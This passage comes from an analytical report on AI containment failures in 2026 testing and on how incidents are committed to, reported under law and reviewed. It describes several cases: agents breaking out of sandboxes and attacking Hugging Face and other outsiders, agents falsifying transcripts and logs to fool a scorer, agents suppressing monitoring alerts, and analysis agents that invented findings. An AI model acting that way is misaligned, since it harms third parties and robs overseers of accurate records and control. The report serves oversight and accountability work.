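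One way is to deposit the list with a third party, such as an auditor or a government institute. A competent third party can also read it, ask why a boundary is missing and perhaps inspect the network. Similarly, under TIBER-EU, a public authority approves the initial documents and assigns a test manager who follows the test throughout. But the public has to trust the third party, which may depend on the operator for business or for access to models.

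The other way is to publish a cryptographic hash of the list. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, and the same text always gives the same string. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but if you add a full stop to the sentence, the hash begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

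Suppose an operator publishes the hash of its boundary list on 1 June. An agent reaches the internet on 2 June, and on 1 July the operator publishes a list that it presents as the original. Anyone can then compute the hash of that list and compare it with the hash published on 1 June.

| What the operator did | Do the hashes match? |
|---|---|
| Published the original list unchanged | Yes |
| Changed the firewall's label to "not relied on" after the incident | No |
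| Wrote on 1 June that the firewall was closed, when it was open | Yes |
| Left the software server off the list from the start | Yes |
| Published hashes of two different lists on 1 June, then revealed the more convenient one | Yes |

A match proves that the text has not changed since the operator published the hash, but not that the list was true or complete. The trick with two lists is easy to prevent if each test has a public number and only one hash. If the list changes during the test, the operator should publish a new hash and keep the old one. The operator also needs to publish the hashes somewhere it can't backdate them, such as a public log that another organisation runs.

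Outsiders may also be able to guess a short list from its hash. With three possible labels for each of the four boundaries, there are only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Anyone who knows the boundary names, the possible labels and the format could hash every version and see which one matches. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the list before hashing it and revealing the string along with the list. NIST describes the same technique, called salting, for protecting stored passwords.

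A hash also can't force the operator to reveal the list, so a company could withhold it after an embarrassing incident. It is best to use both methods, with the operator publishing the hash and the third party holding the text, with permission to release it on an agreed date. The third party can question whether the list is accurate, and the hash would expose any later change by either of them.

### Keeping test material out of training data

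Once a boundary list is public, developers may collect it along with other web pages and train models on it. A future model could then use the list to find the planted weaknesses, or at least to recognise the test. Anthropic says its web crawler doesn't access pages that require a password or sign-in, so operators could put the details behind a login. But a reader could still copy them to an open page, and other companies' crawlers may follow different rules.

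A private test set, like the scenarios AISI keeps for its own use, is a more reliable protection. But outsiders can't find mistakes in a test they can't see, and public tests contain mistakes, such as the broken files in *ImpossibleBench*. A reasonable compromise is to keep current scenarios private and publish them with their boundary lists once they are retired.

Test designers can also put a canary string, a long random marker, in every file of a test. BIG-bench, a large public collection of language-model tests, uses one. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can later reproduce the string, it has probably trained on some of the material, but a model that can't may still have seen the test. The method depends on developers filtering their data, and it misses news articles and paraphrases that describe the test without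 the string.

The markers behind planted weaknesses show testers which route an agent took, and they must stay secret until the run is over. A canary string, by contrast, must be known to developers so that they can filter it out. Testers should include the canary string in the published files but keep it out of the sandbox, because an agent that recognised the string would know it was in a test.

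## Which events must be reported by law, and are deliberate tests exempt?

As of December 2026, neither California nor the EU requires a developer to report an incident merely because containment failed. California's law mostly covers events that kill or injure people, and its exemption for tests is much narrower than press reports suggest. The EU's rules come closer to covering an attack like the one on Hugging Face. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

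### What California counts as an incident

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
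2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

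Only the fourth category can apply when nobody has been harmed. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, amendments had narrowed some of the other categories to events that "actually result in harm".

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual summary without company names. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million faces a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report.

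### What the exclusion for evaluations covers

The law excludes evaluations only in the fourth category. If a model injured someone during a test, the developer might have to report the injury under the third category, whatever the test was for. Two news reports describe the exclusion too broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

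Even in the fourth category, the exclusion applies only if the test was designed to elicit "this behavior," which most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. A developer relying on the exclusion would need to show what the test was designed to elicit and that the deception took place within it. A dated test plan would be good evidence, much stronger than an explanation written after the incident.

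The table applies this reading to four invented cases, assuming that the other conditions of the fourth category are met.

| What the test was designed to elicit | What the agent did | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception of a monitor | Deceived that monitor | Yes |
| An attack on a practice server | Falsified logs to hide its actions from the developer | No |
| Deception of a practice monitor | Deceived the developer's real monitor as well | Unclear |
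| Any kind of bad behaviour | Deceived the developer's real monitor | Unclear |

The third case is difficult because the exclusion refers to a type of behaviour and doesn't distinguish a practice monitor from a real one. A developer could argue that it had designed the test to elicit deception of monitors and that the test had done so. The better reading is that the "context" of an evaluation ends at the boundaries that were meant to hold, but the law doesn't state this.

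The fourth case resembles Anthropic's automated audits, which try to draw out many kinds of bad behaviour. If such a general purpose is enough for the exclusion to apply, it could cover almost anything a model does in an audit.

### Did the attack on Hugging Face qualify?

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later said that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

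The first three categories clearly don't fit, since there are no reports of injuries or of damage approaching $1 billion. The fourth is less clear. Snow spoke before OpenAI and METR published their detailed findings, which showed that agents had looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. But they did so mainly to fool the test's scorer, which is not obviously one of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring", and METR found that they rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people. On the other hand, a cyberattack that lasted days without human oversight is reasonable evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

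The state's conclusion is therefore probably right, but the reason is that the agents' conduct doesn't clearly fit the definition. The exclusion for evaluations would not have protected OpenAI, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking ability.

A later disclosure may fit the fourth category better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents deployed within the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this happened in ordinary work, the exclusion wouldn't apply, and the remaining questions would be whether the agents used deception and how much risk they demonstrated. Because reports are confidential, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

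Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

Newsom's office replies that SB 53 was designed to be updated, but the annual review it requires covers only which models and developers the law applies to, not what counts as an incident. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, said California still needed to get enough information about serious incidents to the government.

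Other provisions of SB 53 could also expose a failure. Large developers must regularly summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that knowingly described a serious failure as a planned test might therefore break the law even if it had no duty to report the event.

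### The EU's broader definition

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 3 defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
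- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Unlike California, the EU sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance, adds deadlines for a first report. Signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta, have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other kinds of serious harm. The five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights.

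The attack on Hugging Face looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched the stolen credentials on 20 July, so a five-day deadline counted from then would have expired on 25 July. But the Act's own definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, and it is unclear whether a developer must report a breach that causes none of the listed harms.

The EU has no exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit a behaviour, but Article 2 has an exemption that may be wider, covering research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, although some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Signatories to the Code, however, are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

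The exemption in Article 2 doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation, so it is unclear whether the phrase would include a laboratory test whose agents got out. It perhaps better fits AISI's test, which deliberately left a connection open, but the institute meant the agents to attack only simulated networks.

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the attack, although the reporting duty had already applied for a year. Neither the Act nor the Code requires anyone to publish individual incident reports.

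### New York moved closer to California

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was better suited to containment failures. It covered a critical failure of technical controls if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The failure of OpenAI's sandbox could plausibly have met that test without anyone being injured.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators. The amended act largely follows California's definitions, so it will probably raise similar doubts about evaluations. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois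 has also enacted a law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Defeated, missing or open on purpose

The next table applies the rules to the three kinds of event. New York's answers would probably match California's.

| Event | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents defeated a network restriction and attacked Hugging Face | No, according to the state, though the fourth category leaves some doubt | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
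| Claude models attacked outsiders through a connection left open by mistake at Irregular | Probably not, because nobody was injured and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything from it | Possibly, if the break-ins were serious enough and the exemption for development doesn't apply |
| Mythos 5 attacked an open-source maintainer through AISI's deliberately open connection | Probably not, because it deceived strangers and not its developer | Doubtful, because the attack failed and AISI found no real-world harm |

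Under all of these rules, the effects on people and property matter much more than what happened to the boundary. Whether the model defeated a boundary or there was none matters mainly in California's fourth category, because a model can't subvert a control that doesn't exist.

California also requires the model's developer to report, even when another organisation ran the test. Anthropic would have to report a qualifying incident at Irregular, so it depends on Irregular to notice and pass on what happened.

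### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are older and more general than SB 53, but does not cite SB 53 itself. Neither law automatically exempts an activity because a company calls it a test.

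The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about how secure its sandboxes were.

The allegation about removed safeguards is weak on its own, because switching off the filters is normal in capability tests. It is stronger when combined with the other allegations, because staff had seen agents misusing the package server weeks before the attack. Even if OpenAI didn't know about the particular flaws, the earlier misuse made it foreseeable that agents might find another way out through the same server.

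The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap is worrying but hard to interpret without knowing what each incident involved, since some may have been serious escapes and others minor out-of-scope actions.

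OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would continue to work with the Attorney General. The incidents involving Anthropic's and Meta's models partly support his first point, but other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI took adequate care.

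California wants the court to end the alleged practices, make OpenAI surrender any resulting profits, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of the two OpenAI entities the state sued. Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated in a 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The allegations remain unproven. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer would not be due before mid-December.

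### How broad should the exemption be?

The main argument for a broad exemption is that developers need to provoke bad behaviour to study it. In Anthropic's Siren test, recent models reached outside their weakened sandbox in 20% to 33% of runs. If developers had to report every such case, 1,000 runs of a similar test would produce 200 to 330 reports at those rates, and almost none would describe a real danger. Developers might then test less or avoid the tests most likely to produce embarrassing results.

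The argument for a narrow exemption is that most of the events of 2026 happened during evaluations. If that alone exempted them, the state would learn least about the period when developers run their most capable models with the fewest safeguards. A developer could also claim after an incident that it had been testing for what went wrong.

A narrow exemption based on boundaries would largely address both concerns. Developers would not have to report an agent that exploited a deliberately planted weakness, but they would have to report the failure of any boundary meant to hold, whatever the test was designed to elicit. Committing to a list of those boundaries before the test would make it difficult for developers to relabel a real failure as a planned one.

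An operator could avoid reporting under this rule by labelling very few boundaries "meant to hold". The rule would also miss AISI's case, in which no boundary was meant to block the internet. The law therefore also needs to require a report of any unauthorised action against an outsider's systems, however the agent reached them. Neither requirement should depend on death or a billion dollars of damage, because a report made after that much harm comes too late to serve as a warning.

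Such a rule would produce more reports, some about minor faults. But if the complaint's figure of about 80 incidents is typical of a large developer, a state office could handle them. Confidentiality would do more than a broad exemption to keep testing candid, because a developer could admit a failure to the state without immediately making it public. SB 53 already keeps reports confidential, but it requires very few of them.

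## What should a public report say, and how can outsiders check it?

California and the EU require incident reports but don't require them to be public, so outsiders depend mostly on what operators choose to disclose. A good disclosure gives readers the facts they need to classify the event and enough evidence to check some of those facts.

### Eight things to report

1. Each boundary the agent reached, and whether the operators meant it to hold
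2. The state each boundary was actually in, and how the operators know
3. The exact words of the agent's instructions
4. The targets and actions the test permitted
5. The safeguards the operators had switched off, and whether the model still had its safety training
6. The number of runs they searched, the number with the same fault, and the number in which the agent went too far
7. How they found the event
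8. What they still don't know

The first four items give the four facts about a boundary. The exact words matter because a summary can easily change "You have no internet access" to "We told the agent to stay offline", which would make the agent look disobedient.

The other four help readers decide how far to trust the account. For example, knowing how operators found an event helps readers judge what they may have missed. An alert about Tor traffic led AISI to its incident, and an agent that used only ordinary connections might not have triggered it. But AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, so its count of ten affected runs doesn't depend on that alert.

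A report can cover all eight items briefly. Suppose a technician leaves the firewall off in the invented network, and an agent attacks a stranger's website. The operator could write:

> We meant the firewall to block all outside traffic, but according to its log, it was off from 2 to 5 June. The agent's instructions were: "Retrieve the flag from the practice server. Do not access anything outside this network." Only the practice server was in scope. The hacking filters were off, but the model had its usual safety training. We ran 400 tests in those four days and searched them all. In 31, the agent loaded an outside page, and in one of these it broke into a website. The website's owner alerted us on 9 June. We don't know whether the agent thought the website was real.

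A reader can tell from this that containment failed, that the agent broke a rule it had been given, and that it didn't escape.

Existing standards cover parts of the list, but the information usually goes in private documents. NIST recommends rules of engagement, which are for the testers and their client. Anthropic's August practices put the scope in the prompt, which the public may never see.

On 28 July 2026, METR published questions for investigating an agent's conduct after an incident. It used close versions of six of them at OpenAI. These six cover which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. An investigator could answer all six without establishing which boundaries the operator had meant to hold.

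### How the 2026 disclosures compare

The table shows which items each organisation has made public about its main incident. For OpenAI, that is the attack on Hugging Face.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI | Irregular | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries meant to hold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Press reports only |
| Their actual state | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Press reports only |
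| Exact instructions | No | For one run of seven | Yes | Summary only | No |
| Scope | Partly | Yes, that the prompts set none | Yes | Partly | No |
| Safeguards switched off | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Runs searched and affected | Affected agents, through METR | Yes | Yes | Only a rate | No |
| How the operator found it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| What remains unknown | Mostly through METR | Yes | Yes | Only that an audit continues | No |

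AISI published the most complete disclosure, a week after discovering the incident. OpenAI's account of events is far longer but leaves out the exact instructions. Meta's column is nearly empty because the company confirmed its incident but apparently hasn't published its own report.

Anthropic released the full transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. This is probably the most useful document for outsiders, because they can check Anthropic's interpretation against the model's words and actions. Anthropic considers this transcript the most worrying, so the company can't have chosen it to look good.

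Irregular does not name its customers in its report, which it timed to follow their public statements. This was considerate to them, but it left readers to piece together one fault from several companies' announcements. OpenAI describes how its incident at Irregular happened but does not say which model was involved or how many runs were affected.

Outsiders can compare overlapping accounts of the same events. The accounts of Irregular's tests disagree about how many scenarios were involved, so readers know to ask about that number. Agreement can be less informative when the accounts aren't independent. OpenAI's description of the AISI incident matches AISI's own, but OpenAI had learned of the incident from AISI.

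### Why first reports change

Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions, so waiting for a complete investigation would have left them unaware for longer.

Moving that quickly led Anthropic to miss an incident at first. The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. The AI agents that carried out the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts, which contained the fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR. The outside review therefore improved the public account before METR published anything about it.

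Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", wording that does not rule out milder ones.

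Finding all four incidents again is only weak evidence that the search detects most incidents. If the search detects each incident independently with the same probability *q*, it finds all four with probability *q*^4, which is 5% when *q* is about 0.47. The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only detection rates below about 47%. Even that bound is too high if the people designing the search knew what the four incidents looked like.

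Anthropic could better estimate the search's miss rate by having people who don't know how the search works invent incidents, then planting these among the transcripts. If 60 incidents were planted and the search found them all, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 5% for incidents of that kind. Real incidents might still be harder to recognise.

The number of transcripts searched is also a poor denominator for a failure rate. Seven affected runs among 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 69 million, but a company could make that rate arbitrarily small by searching more transcripts of ordinary work. Readers need a rate based on the number of runs with the same fault.

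AISI was also reviewing its past transcripts and had scanned around 40,000 of them, containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI has reported in stages, with an incident report in August, an account of its security changes on 1 October and a study of the model's conduct on 23 October.

Early claims about boundaries have held up best. Irregular's connection was open by mistake, and OpenAI's agents did defeat a network restriction. The biggest changes were to claims about what the models believed or wanted. First reports should therefore separate the network evidence from any interpretation of the model. Operators should also date these reports and keep earlier versions online so that readers can see the revisions.

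### What METR and Redwood Research could check at OpenAI

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

For the first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how an attack worked, but not how many agents stayed out of it. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 different transcripts. METR substantially revised its report as a result.

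METR also tested whether the larger set of transcripts was complete. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It estimated from this sample that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is a good check because if a company withheld transcripts, some messages would have no matching transcript, although OpenAI had also supplied the messages.

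The researchers couldn't query the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and says its own staff had no access either. That ruled out the kind of edited re-run that exposed the weakness in Anthropic's first explanation.

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Several subjects were also out of scope:

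- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards
- the full extent of the break-in
- OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs
- how training had produced the behaviour

The alert of 27 June fell within the dates METR's investigation covered, but the seven agreed questions were about the agents and the test, not the staff who let the run continue. METR also didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking that report's claims wasn't part of its task. METR's investigation therefore doesn't confirm OpenAI's whole account.

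#### AI agents did most of the reading

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person would need about 50 hours to read a transcript of just one million tokens, so three people reading for ten hours a day would finish three or four of that length in six days. METR therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI.

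These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the researchers could check properly. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One such agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader wrote that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

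GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack it analyzed. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that METR would have noticed. Using a model from a second developer would reduce this risk. People could also classify a random sample of transcripts before seeing the AI's answers, which would at least give readers an error rate.

#### Records that the agents couldn't reach

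Agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. A transcript alone is therefore not enough evidence, and reviewers need a second record, such as a network log, from a system the agents can't access. Reviewers can then investigate any discrepancies between the two.

A second record would also have helped with timing. METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team had to estimate them and test its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

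Operators should copy their records as soon as they suspect an incident. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had probably gained enough control to edit it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages in any important way but can't rule it out.

#### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the text discloses. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others.

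METR took no payment apart from the credits, but OpenAI still had some influence over it. METR says it knew that a report might discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. This candour is reassuring, but a company that can refuse future reviews has leverage over the reviewer even if it deletes nothing from the current report, so on a strict view such a review isn't independent.

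A standing agreement signed before anything goes wrong would weaken that leverage. It could let the reviewer choose the dates and draw its own sample of transcripts, both of which OpenAI controlled in this case.

### Have METR's other incident reviews appeared?

As of early December 2026, METR doesn't appear to have published its reviews of the Anthropic and AISI incidents, so there are no independent findings on either.

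Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 9 September. Unlike the agreement at OpenAI, it lets METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and so look for a wider pattern. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. The first term was eight weeks, which would have ended on 4 November if it began with the announcement. The two organisations can extend it, so a delay is not a sign that anything has gone wrong.

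The status of AISI's review is less clear. AISI was still settling the review's scope with METR in August, and Järviniemi and colleagues wrote on 23 October that AISI was sharing the transcripts.

METR has published two reviews of Anthropic on other subjects, under very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal document, and Anthropic could redact or veto the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed only some wording and a point of method after its feedback.

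The second review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was based on much greater access. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) had reported in October that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as employees do. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

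With more access, a reviewer can reach better-supported conclusions, but the company also has more to withhold from the public report. METR handled this sensibly by securing the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and by publishing a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An incident review could include a similar table covering the eight items above. Readers would then know, for example, whether the reviewer had seen the exact instructions, even if the company wouldn't publish them.

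### What should stay private?

The victims have the strongest claim to privacy, because a transcript of a real break-in can contain passwords, customer records and the names of people who had nothing to do with the test. In their joint work on the AISI incident, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted copies. Järviniemi and colleagues based their results on the full versions but replaced names with labels in the passages they published.

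Redaction can remove evidence that readers need. For example, readers can't fully judge whether Mythos 5 should have recognised the GitHub maintainer as a real person without details that would also identify the maintainer. An outside reviewer can help by reading the unredacted original and checking whether the published summary is fair.

Operators should contact the victims before publishing anything. AISI notified GitHub first, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to tell the users the agent had contacted. Victims can then check for damage the operator can't see. They can also decide whether to speak publicly, as Hugging Face did.

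Security concerns more often justify delaying the release of details than withholding them permanently. If an agent found a new flaw in widely used software, the operator should withhold the method until the developer has fixed the flaw. But the operator can immediately report that a boundary meant to hold has failed, because that doesn't tell an attacker how to repeat the attack.

Sharing transcripts with reviewers also gives attackers more places to steal them from. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its public systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Reading the material at the operator's offices, as METR did at OpenAI, reduces this risk but also limits how long reviewers can spend on it. Irregular recommends agreeing before an incident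 on how to share transcripts, which would avoid negotiating the terms during an emergency.

Operators may also worry that publishing a prompt will spoil the test for future models. That is a good reason to protect tests still in use, but a weak one after a serious incident if the operator has retired the scenario. Irregular, for example, has disabled the evaluation in which its fictional company shared a real company's name. If other tests reuse parts of a prompt, the operator can still quote the sentences about the network and the permitted targets, which matter most for classifying the event and reveal almost nothing about how to solve the task.
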